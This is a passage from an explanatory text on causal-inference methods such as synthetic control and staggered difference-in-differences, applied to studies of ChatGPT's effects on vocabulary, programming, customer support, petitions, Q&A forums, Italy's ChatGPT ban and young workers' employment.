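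The early rise is clear only in science and technology. In the general sample, the estimate is compatible with anything from a 15 percent fall to a 32 percent rise. Yakura and colleagues also analyzed 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and again got a p-value of 0.010 for "delve". This is the smallest p-value the test can give with 100 comparison words (1/101), so "delve" ranked first among the 101 words in both collections.

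One comparison word, "dose", may have exaggerated the estimated effect. It made up a fifth of the synthetic "delve", and podcasters presumably said it unusually often during the vaccination campaigns of 2021. If they said it less once the pandemic faded, the synthetic control would have fallen for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, making the gap too large. But this cannot explain the whole result. When the researchers weighted all 100 words by similarity instead, the p-value was still 0.040. The rate at which science and technology podcasts used "delve", measured without any synthetic control, also rose by about half.

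The result doesn't depend on one word. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favors most, 28 became more common relative to their synthetic controls, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly declined. On average, the words' growth sped up by about 7 percent a year. When the researchers randomly shuffled the scores for how strongly ChatGPT favors each word, the average speedup for the top 36 rarely exceeded 3 percent. They also pretended that ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates and found almost no change on average, so a general drift in the language would not explain the speedup.

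The method estimates a difference between words, so it leaves out any effect ChatGPT has had on how often people use the neutral words.

By late 2025 the rise in "delve" had disappeared, and in the general sample the word was about a third less common than its synthetic control. The trend reversed around mid-2024, when OpenAI replaced the free version of ChatGPT with a model that used the word less and people were starting to recognize "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it. If so, ChatGPT caused the fall as well as the rise, and a study that averaged over the whole period might have found no effect. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common than their synthetic controls.

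### Absorbed words or AI-written scripts?

Academics often read their talks from notes, and a chatbot may have written some of those notes. The YouTube result therefore shows that ChatGPT's vocabulary reached people's speech, but not that the speakers had adopted it as their own.

The podcasts are better evidence. Yakura and colleagues kept only episodes with at least two speakers and several exchanges between them. They also trained a classifier, about 90 percent accurate, on people's ratings of how spontaneous a recording sounded, based on signs such as filler words and false starts. If a tenth of the remaining episodes were still scripted, and these had originally used "delve" as often as the rest, they could have produced the entire 44 percent rise by using the word about five times as often as before. That much growth is possible, since "delves" appeared in 28 times as many biomedical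 abstracts as Kobak and colleagues predicted. The filter therefore makes scripts a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", the chatbot consistently used one word, chosen at random. After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

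So people can absorb words from a chatbot without a script and without being aware of it. But the experiment tested everyday words within a single session, so it doesn't show how much of the rise of words like "delve" in podcasts came from this. Some podcasters may have picked up "delve" from AI-edited articles or from each other. These routes count toward the effect on society just as much as talking to ChatGPT directly does.

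### Programming in countries with and without ChatGPT

When ChatGPT launched, it was available in some countries but not others. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) used this difference to estimate ChatGPT's effect on activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study compared 120 countries that had access with 27 that did not, using quarterly data from 2020 onward. The table gives its estimates per 100,000 people, with standard errors in brackets. A push is an upload of code, and a repository is a software project.

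| Outcome | Baseline average | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 742 | +899 (147) | +595 (437) | +646 (146) |
| Repositories | 1,098 | +1,657 (342) | +465 (621) | +205 (134) |
| Developer accounts | 527 | +579 (109) | +14 (204) | +52 (46) |

Difference-in-differences gives large and statistically significant effects on all three outcomes. Its estimate for developer accounts implies that ChatGPT more than doubled their number soon after it came out, which is hard to believe. Synthetic difference-in-differences puts that increase at less than a tenth as much, and it is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for repositories shrinks almost as much, while the estimate for pushes changes fairly little. Synthetic control gives a similar figure for pushes, but it is so uncertain that the effect could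 be anything from a fall of about 260 to a rise of about 1,450.

Synthetic control isn't always the more cautious method, though. Quispe and Grijalba also counted developers by programming language. For R, a language used in statistics, difference-in-differences and its synthetic version both gave an increase of 0.3 to 0.4 developers per 100,000 people. Ordinary synthetic control gave 3.2, nearly 13 times the baseline average. The most likely reason is that the countries with ChatGPT already had more R programmers than any weighted average of the other 27. Ordinary synthetic control compares only the levels after the launch, so it counts a gap that existed before it as an effect.

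The study's conclusions depend on the assumption that whatever determined where ChatGPT was available was unrelated to other trends in those countries. There is good reason to doubt this, because the estimate for developer accounts fell by 91 percent when the countries were weighted differently. Reweighting should have made little difference if the two groups of countries had been following parallel trends. Part of the reason for the drop may be that equal percentage growth adds more accounts where programming was already common, so those countries would pull ahead in absolute numbers with or without ChatGPT.

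Weighting can correct for differences that were visible before the launch, but not for later events that mainly affected one group. Russia, where access to ChatGPT was restricted, had invaded Ukraine nine months before the launch, and many of its programmers were leaving the country. If they kept leaving, their departure would widen the gap between countries with and without ChatGPT. Quispe and Grijalba calculated their standard errors by repeatedly resampling the countries, which shows how much the results depend on which countries are in the data, but not whether the countries without ChatGPT would have diverged from the others anyway.

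One check would be to run the same analysis on the quarters before the real launch, pretending that ChatGPT had launched a year earlier. If pushes appeared to jump at the false launch date too, the estimate for the real launch could not be trusted. The paper reports no such test, and with only 11 quarters before the real launch, there would be little data left for the matching. The period the estimates cover is also unclear. According to the text, the data end in early 2023, but 2,352 observations for 147 countries is 16 quarters each, which would run to the end of 2023.

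Bias can also make the estimated effect too small. Some programmers in countries without official access probably used ChatGPT anyway, through services that hide a user's location, which would make the two groups more alike.

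## What do staggered rollouts, bans and outages show?

Companies and governments sometimes create differences in access to an AI system without meaning to run an experiment. A website may release a feature in one country before another, a regulator may block a chatbot for a month, or a server may crash. Researchers call these episodes natural experiments. They are useful when the reason some people have access and others don't has little to do with the outcome under study.

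### Later adopters as a comparison

A staggered rollout can help researchers estimate a system's effect even if everyone eventually gets the system. Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to its Leeds office in March and its Bristol office in June. From March to May, Bristol shows how work in Leeds might have changed without the assistant. Bristol may be a better comparison than an office that never gets the assistant, since whatever made the assistant suitable for Leeds probably applies to Bristol too. But the timing has to be unrelated to the outcome. If the company started with Leeds because performance there was slipping, the two offices were not on parallel trends.

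When units adopt on many different dates, researchers usually present the results as an event study. They renumber the months so that each unit adopts in month 0, and estimate the effect separately for every month before and after. Each estimate is a difference-in-differences measured from month −1. A plot of these estimates shows whether the effect came at once, grew or faded. Researchers also check that the estimates for the months before adoption are close to zero, because larger ones would suggest that the trends already differed.

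The estimates at the right-hand end of the plot come only from the earliest adopters, because nobody else has had the system that long. If early adopters benefit more than later ones, the line can rise even though nobody's benefit is growing.

### How the standard regression can get the sign wrong

For years, economists analyzed staggered rollouts with a two-way fixed-effects regression, which gives each unit and each period its own constant:

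outcome = unit constant + period constant + β × treated + error

"Treated" is 0 until the unit gets the system and 1 from then on. Analysts read β as the average effect. If there are two groups and two periods, and only one group adopts the system, β is the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) shows that when there are several adoption dates, β is a weighted average of all the two-group comparisons in the data. Some of these comparisons use units that already have the system as the control group for units that are just getting it.

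In the following invented example, both groups would have stayed at 10 without the system.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters (from period 2) | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late adopters (from period 3) | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The effect on early adopters is 2 at first and then grows to 6. Late adopters gain 2 as soon as they adopt. Comparing early with late adopters between periods 1 and 2 gives (12 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 2, which is correct. But the regression also compares late with early adopters between periods 2 and 3, which gives (12 − 10) − (16 − 12) = −2. This estimate is negative, even though the system helped both groups, because it subtracts the early adopters' further gain of 4 instead of the change late adopters would have seen without the system, which was zero.

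If the groups are the same size, the regression gives these two comparisons equal weight, so β is 0. Written in terms of the three true effects, the calculation is

β = 2 + ½ × 2 − ½ × 6 = 0

The early adopters' later effect, the largest of the three, has a negative weight. If it had grown to 8 instead of 6, β would be −1.

The survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) calls comparisons that use already-treated units as controls "forbidden comparisons". They are harmless if the effect is constant over time, because the effect on early adopters then doesn't change as later ones join. That is a poor assumption for AI, since users get better at working with a system and developers keep updating it. Negative weights are also a particular risk in the later stages of an AI rollout. According to *Two-way fixed effects estimators with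 heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), they are most likely in periods when most groups already have the treatment and for groups that have had it for a long time.

The problem also occurs in real data. In *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), a study of American minimum-wage increases, about 20 percent of the regression's weight fell on comparisons with states that had already raised their minimum wage. The average estimate was −0.006 from those comparisons and +0.006 from comparisons with states that had not raised it.

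### Comparing only with units not yet treated

The repair is to drop the forbidden comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each group of units that adopted at the same time, in each later period:

effect = (group's outcome now − its outcome just before adopting) − (the same change among units still without the system)

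For the early adopters in period 2, this gives the correct answer of 2. In period 3, everyone has the system, so the method gives no estimate. If a third group had never adopted the system and had stayed at 10, the method would give period 3 effects of 6 for the early adopters and 2 for the late adopters. The analyst can then average the effects by calendar date, by adoption group, or by time since adoption, which produces an event study.

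This corrects how the regression averages its comparisons, but each comparison still depends on parallel trends, at least among units with similar recorded characteristics. When Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to minimum wages and teenage employment, they found evidence against parallel trends even after adjusting for such characteristics. The method also assumes that units keep the treatment once they have it, which is doubtful for a chatbot that people try for a week and abandon.

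### An AI assistant for customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies a rollout that a large American software company staggered mostly for practical reasons. The assistant, built on one of OpenAI's language models, suggests replies to customer-support agents during customer chats. Agents first had to attend a three-hour online training session, but only two people ran these sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licenses. Managers also avoided training a whole team at once, which would have kept customers waiting, so colleagues on the same team started at different times. The average share of a team with access rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to about 70 percent in January 2021.

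Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Part of this gap existed beforehand, because the agents who later got the assistant were already resolving 2.0. After adjusting for each agent's usual performance and growing experience, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15 percent. In the event study, most of the gain appeared in the first month and a little more in the second, after which it held steady. Forbidden comparisons cause little bias when an effect levels off this quickly, and the newer methods gave similar or larger estimates.

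The effect varied widely with skill. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 percent more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer ratings fell slightly.

The main threat to these results is that managers chose who went to training. If they favored agents who were about to improve anyway, the estimates are too high. As a check, the researchers replaced each agent's own start date with the date when the first member of the agent's team started using the assistant, because managers' opinions of individual agents should affect that date less. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour, mainly because this version also found a higher resolution rate. The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents, but its records did not identify the control group. The researchers could identify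 only 22 of the treated agents, so they compared those agents with other colleagues and found gains of about the same size as in the full rollout. All three comparisons indicate that the assistant raised productivity, but the largest estimate is nearly twice the main one.

Spillovers are probably small here, because support agents work alone and one agent's performance does not directly affect another's. But the study covers one company and has no data on wages or hiring. A 15 percent gain could lead a company to employ fewer agents, or to offer more support with the same number.

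### An AI tool for writing petitions

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause, and it staggered the rollout by country. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had access from the start of October, but Australians got it in late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses Australia as the comparison for the eleven weeks in between. Its data stop before Australia got the tool, so no forbidden comparison can arise.

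They compared these eleven weeks with the 65 weeks before Change.org began testing the tool, using 279,131 petitions in all. They left out the 26 weeks of testing, because outsiders could not tell which users had seen the tool.

| Outcome | Typical level | Estimated effect (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words (47 to 60) |
| Median reading difficulty | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades (1.1 to 1.8) |
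| Average similarity between petitions | 0.24 | +0.056 (0.049 to 0.063) |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | about 35% | −2.5 points (−6.4 to +1.3) |

Petitions became longer, harder to read and more alike, but the share that attracted a comment did not rise, nor did the share that reached ten signatures. The range for comments rules out an improvement of more than about one percentage point but is compatible with a sizable fall, so the tool may have done harm.

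Independent raters judged the petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, so bad drafting doesn't seem to be the explanation. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may lack local knowledge, that readers may distrust text that looks AI-written, or that people may put less effort into promoting a petition they did not write themselves. Competition could also play a part, because a better petition, like a chatbot-improved cover letter, might gain only at the expense of others.

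The researchers also followed 4,611 people who wrote two petitions. Among those who gained access to the tool between the two, the odds of getting a comment were 25 percent lower for the second petition. This is weak evidence of harm, because the odds also fell by about 17 percent among people who had no access for either petition, and the margins of error are wide enough that the two declines could be equal.

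The main comparison depends heavily on Australia. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends were too different, so the researchers used them only in a synthetic control analysis, which gave consistent results. Anything unusual in Australia during those eleven weeks would count toward the estimated effect. For example, Australia held a national referendum on October 14, which might have drawn extra comments to Australian petitions and made the tool look worse. The referendum could hardly explain why petitions elsewhere suddenly grew by half, so the language results are much more secure than the result for comments.

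Australians could still ask ChatGPT to write a petition and paste in the answer, so the study estimates what a built-in tool added when general chatbots were already available.

### Forums where ChatGPT was less useful

Access can also differ because a system works badly for some people or is hard for them to reach. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, used such differences to study Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Weekly posts there fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. They had already been falling by about 7,000 each year, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix ChatGPT's effect with the existing decline.

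The researchers chose four comparison forums. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT then handled poorly. Relative to these forums, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15 percent on average over the six months. The standard error implies a range of roughly 5 to 24 percent. The weekly estimates of this decline grew as more people took up ChatGPT and settled at about 25 percent by the end of April 2023.

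ChatGPT seems to have replaced good questions as well as bad ones. The votes posts received hardly changed, and posting fell by a little over a fifth among both inexperienced and experienced users, but by only about 8 percent among first-time posters. This last result is in dispute, because a synthetic control study that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite found a similar overall fall but a sharp drop among new users.

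The researchers describe 25 percent as a lower bound, since some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and some mathematicians used ChatGPT too. But Stack Overflow might have declined relative to the other forums even without ChatGPT, in which case the estimate could be too high. The result holds when the Russian and Chinese forums are excluded, so the war in Ukraine, for example, is unlikely to explain it. With only four comparison forums, though, a placebo test could not give a p-value below 1/5.

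### Two studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. Developers had no say in the timing, which removes the problem of people choosing when to adopt. Two research groups used the ban to study programmers on GitHub and reached conflicting conclusions.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and four after. Italian users were about as likely as before to produce something on a given day, but less likely to close an "issue", GitHub's term for a reported bug or request. Less experienced users, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, unexpectedly became about 8 percent more likely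 to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that took them a long time to fix.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared Italy with France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. The combined number of new projects, code updates and proposed changes fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. Among novices, defined as the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2 percent.

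The two studies may disagree because they measured different outcomes. A programmer who works every day but writes less code would count as less productive in the longer study, by Bonabi and colleagues, but as unchanged in the main analysis of the shorter one, by Kreitmeir and Raschky. The studies also used different comparison countries and different definitions of a novice. Their lengths do not explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues estimate a fall of 7.9 percent in the first week of the ban alone, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined.

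The longer study has a firmer baseline, because four days are a poor guide to how a programmer normally works, but its results are also uncertain. The estimated falls for the four weeks of the ban were 8, 3, 1 and 7 percent, and only the first is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. What the researchers call knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, did not change noticeably during the ban but was 9.6 percent higher afterwards than before. Bonabi and colleagues attribute this increase to the return of ChatGPT. However, developers had the same access before the ban, so access alone cannot easily explain the increase. If Italy had diverged from France and Portugal for some other reason, a similar divergence could account for part of the 6.4 percent.

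The findings have also changed with the analysis. An earlier version of the shorter study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), mainly found that users affiliated with an organization became about 50 percent less likely to release software in the first two working days. With many possible outcomes and subgroups, a few will show large changes by chance. The 2024 version corrects for this, and the increase in accepted changes among less experienced users remains significant.

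The researchers also disagree about what Italians could use instead of ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues report that neither was available in Europe until after their study period. If Bonabi and colleagues are right, the ban left Italians with no major general-purpose chatbot, rather than only making them switch to another one.

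### From the effect of a ban to the effect of use

A ban does not stop everyone from using ChatGPT. After Italy's ban, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) jumped, as did use of the Tor network, and both tools can hide a user's location. Both studies therefore estimate the effect of the ban, which is probably smaller than the effect of losing access to ChatGPT completely.

If researchers know how much use fell, they can treat the ban as an instrument, as with the brands of petrol stations, and divide one difference-in-differences by another:

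effect of use = (outcome change in the banning country − outcome change in the comparison) / (change in use in the banning country − change in use in the comparison)

Suppose that, relative to the comparison country, the ban lowers the share of people using the chatbot by 20 percentage points and the average outcome by 1 unit. The effect of use is then −1/−0.2 = 5 units. Only one person in five stopped using the chatbot, so those people must have lost an average of 5 units for the overall average to fall by 1. The estimate applies only to people who stopped because of the ban. Those who kept using the chatbot through a VPN may well have valued it more.

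Neither Italian study measured how much ChatGPT use fell, so nobody can calculate this ratio for them. A 6.4 percent fall in output would imply that developers who stopped using ChatGPT lost about 16 percent if the ban reduced use among developers by 40 percentage points, or about 32 percent if it reduced use by 20 points.

The ratio needs more assumptions than an ordinary difference-in-differences. Use must have been on parallel trends in the two countries, not just the outcome. The ban must not lead anyone to start using the chatbot, for example through publicity. It must also affect the outcome only by reducing use. If 30 percent of people get around the ban, and the trouble of doing so lowers each one's outcome by 1 unit, the average outcome falls by 1.3 instead of 1. The ratio then rises from 5 to 6.5, although the chatbot benefits its users no more than before.

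The effect of use must also be stable. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015), which analyzes this ratio, assumes that the average effect on people who were already using the treatment does not change over time. AI systems can easily violate this assumption. Suppose that before the ban, half the people in the banning country and a fifth of those in the comparison country use a chatbot worth 5 units to each user. In the month of the ban, an update raises that value to 7.

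- In the banning country, use falls to 30 percent, so the chatbot's contribution to the average outcome goes from 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, a fall of 0.4.
- In the comparison country, it goes from 0.2 × 5 = 1 to 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, a rise of 0.4.

The difference is −0.8, and dividing by −0.2 gives 4, which is less than the chatbot was worth either before or after the update.

*Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2024) instead assumes that outcomes would have moved in parallel without the ban. That assumption would fail in the example, because the update would have raised the average outcome by 1 unit in the banning country and 0.4 in the other. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing comparison countries where the chatbot was equally popular before the ban.

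Random assignment avoids much of this. In the Alibaba experiment, 17.9 percent of the staff given access to the AI assistant never used it. *Generative AI in Action* could use the random offer of access as an instrument for actual use, without assuming that two countries would have followed parallel trends.

### What a short interruption can miss

Outages are even shorter than bans, but their causes can be closer to random. On September 10, 2020, the customer-support assistant stopped giving suggestions because an engineer crashed the system with a load test, which was unrelated to the customers writing in that day. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared chats during the larger outages with chats from before agents had the assistant. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare and the problems customers raised during them may have been unusual. Agents who had used the assistant for a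 few months stayed faster during outages than they had been before they got it, so an outage does not show how they would have performed if they had never had it.

The same difficulty applies to bans. Suppose that a chatbot shifts some opinion by 1 point a month for two years, 24 points in all, and that a regulator then blocks it for a month. If people keep the opinions they have already formed, the block prevents only the next 1-point shift. Even a perfect estimate of the ban's effect would therefore leave out the 24 points that came before it.

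An interruption can also exaggerate an AI system's effect. A programmer who loses ChatGPT in the middle of a project has to find another way to finish it, whereas one who never had it would already have a routine. Effects that depend on organizations may not show up at all. A company is unlikely to rehire the support staff it has replaced if it expects a ban to end within weeks, and universities would not rewrite their courses.

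Researchers could learn more from longer gaps in access, but these gaps tend to close. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their comparison in May 2023, although posting on Stack Overflow continued to fall, to about 30,000 posts a week by May 2024. By 2024, capable models were available in Russia and China and had become much better at mathematics, so researchers could no longer use any of the four comparison forums to estimate what would have happened without these models.

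## Has AI reduced jobs for young workers, and why do the studies disagree?

Since ChatGPT came out, employment has fallen among young Americans in occupations such as software development and customer service. Economists disagree about whether AI is the reason. ChatGPT became available across the United States on the same day, and no state adopted it late or banned it temporarily, which would have provided a comparison. Most studies therefore compare occupations instead of places.

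### Exposure scores

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work an AI system could affect. The most widely used scores come from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, which uses O*NET, a US government database of the typical tasks in more than 900 occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which eight score 1, four score 0.5 and eight score 0, would score (8 + 2)/20 = 0.5. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from 0 for dishwashers to 1 for mathematicians.

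A high exposure score does not mean that AI will reduce employment. A firm whose programmers work twice as fast could employ fewer of them or take on more projects. A high score also does not mean that people in the occupation use AI. According to a review published by Brookings, an American research institute, several clerical occupations have high exposure but little AI use. Some researchers therefore prefer the Anthropic Economic Index, which estimates how many conversations with the chatbot Claude concern each occupation's tasks. It also separates automation, where users hand over a task, from uses where they work on it with Claude.

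Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) point out in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* that scores based on an occupation's tasks avoid the confounding that arises when firms and workers choose whether to adopt AI. A study that uses these scores estimates something closer to the effect of having access to AI than the effect of using it.

### ChatGPT's launch as a natural experiment

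With an AI exposure score for each occupation, the analyst can use difference-in-differences. This method uses the change in employment in less exposed occupations since November 2022 to estimate what would have happened in more exposed ones without AI. The result is a relative effect, so it can't show whether total employment rose or fell.

Parallel trends is a strong assumption here. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, with more graduates and more remote work than the rest. In March 2022, eight months before the launch, the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate increases in four decades. Technology firms were also reversing a pandemic hiring boom, and a tax change that year raised the cost of employing software developers for research.

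The launch date also marks AI's arrival only roughly, because language models were improving before November 2022 and have improved much faster since.

### A 19 percent shortfall

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, analyzed records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure score.

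Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations at the launch, there would have been 110 if employment had kept pace with the less exposed occupations, but there were only 89:

89/110 − 1 = −0.19

About half of the 19 percent shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report is a decline in the number of young workers in exposed occupations. The other half is growth that those occupations missed, so they did not lose 19 percent of their young workers.

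By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. The paper's first version reported 13 percent for that month, using a regression that adjusted for each firm's overall hiring. Comparing that 13 percent with today's 19 percent would exaggerate how much the gap has grown.

Several details fit the idea that AI is replacing the work of novices. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed occupations have not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. The shortfall is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI for automation. When the researchers included three measures of AI use in the same analysis, young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, but collaborative use showed no such pattern.

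Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their results descriptive facts, not causal estimates. They point out that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT's release, that the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys. They also find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms they followed grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

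### Signs of decline before ChatGPT

If ChatGPT caused the decline, exposed occupations should have shown no unusual weakness until its launch in late 2022. Frank and colleagues tested this with monthly unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025. For each of 22 broad occupational groups in each state, they calculated unemployment risk, which is the number of people claiming benefits divided by the number employed. This risk had long been much lower in exposed occupations than in others, but the gap began to narrow in early 2022. After the launch, the risk in exposed occupations leveled off instead of rising further.

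They also had a computer search for break dates. It found breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 in all five exposure groups, and another between April and June 2023 in the three most exposed groups. These dates are less informative than they look because the search required at least 12 months between breaks, and most of the dates after April 2020 are exactly 12 months apart. The search could not have placed a break in November 2022 after placing one in April 2022. The April 2022 break also appears in the least exposed occupations, so it may reflect the whole economy's recovery from the pandemic.

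Unemployment claims also miss many young workers, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore examined millions of LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to start in highly exposed jobs, but this shortfall also began before the launch. The shortfall was at least as clear for highly paid jobs as for exposed ones, which suggests a broader problem for new graduates.

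*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) used a database of 238 million American job postings and found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations also peaked before ChatGPT's release, in March and April 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet work for Google, which sells AI, but Frank and colleagues cite researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who also date the relative decline to before ChatGPT. Postings are an imperfect guide to employment, though. In early 2020 they fell more in exposed occupations than in others, but the ADP records show that young workers' employment held up better in the exposed occupations.

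Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that firms could have responded to AI so quickly. Nearly half of the decline in employment among young software developers and customer service workers had occurred by June 2023, two months before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT with the privacy guarantees that companies wanted.

### Why a hiring freeze looks like a youth problem

*Looking for the Ladder* raises an objection about the age pattern. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so employment in the 22–25 group falls from 400 to 300, or by 25 percent. Every other age group stays the same size, because younger workers age in to replace those who age out.

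Any general hiring slowdown in exposed occupations would therefore appear to affect only young workers, so the lack of a gap among older workers is weak evidence that AI is replacing novices in particular. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same divergence appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where workers in more and less AI-exposed occupations start at more similar ages. This makes graduation timing a less likely explanation for the gap between occupations. But it doesn't fix the problem with comparing younger and older workers, and a hiring freeze would change the age mix in the same way whether AI or interest rates caused it.

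### Can interest rates explain the decline?

Frank and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a regression whose central terms were

log of unemployment risk = … + a × exposure × interest rate + b × exposure × after launch

When they left out the term with a, the estimate of b was large, implying that unemployment risk rose by about 82 percent after the launch in a fully exposed occupation relative to an unexposed one. When they included the term, the estimate became negative and was no longer statistically significant.

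This result shows that the apparent effect of ChatGPT is fragile, but it does not show that interest rates caused the rise. The rate exceeded 3 percent in only two months before the launch and stayed above that level for nearly all of the period afterwards. The two terms therefore increase almost together, so the interest rate term could capture an effect of AI. Frank and colleagues regard this overlap as the main reason not to treat the launch as a natural experiment.

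Both sides in the dispute cite a 2020 study of monetary policy by Zens, Böck and Zörner to support opposite conclusions. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate increases do more harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, used the study's estimates for individual occupations and found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI.

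Adjusting for this sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimated gap for young workers. This is good evidence against the claim that exposed occupations generally suffer most when rates rise, but weaker evidence against the claim that they suffered most in 2022, because the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and do not distinguish young workers from old. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall, which is a better argument against interest rates as the explanation.

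When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each firm's overall hiring in each month, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier decline at least partly to causes other than AI. A start in 2024 would fit the pace at which companies adopted chatbots. However, that date is uncertain, because the estimates that adjust for firms' hiring were more sensitive than the simple comparison to the improved occupation codes used in the August revision.

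The same revision has more convincing evidence about the technology industry. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly, so the pandemic hiring boom at those firms and the tax change for software research can't be the whole explanation.

### The effect of adjusting for education

The following estimates from Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. They cover workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

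| Adjusted for | Employment gap, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 (4) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 (4) |
| Remote work | −15 (5) |
| Share of college graduates | −9 (5) |
| All three | −8 (6) |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and whether to adjust depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, or if demand for graduates weakened for some other reason, education is a confounder and the adjusted estimate of −9 is better. But AI may be especially good at using the written knowledge that colleges teach. In that case an occupation's share of graduates partly measures its exposure to AI, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above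 35 percent.

The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP records, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey. The survey's margin of error ranges from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1, which rules out a decline as large as ADP's nationally. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and excludes new ones by design. Young people may have found work at small or new companies instead.

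### How much can earlier trends prove?

*Pretest with Caution* (Roth 2022) showed that the usual tests for parallel trends before an event often miss differences in trends large enough to seriously bias the results.

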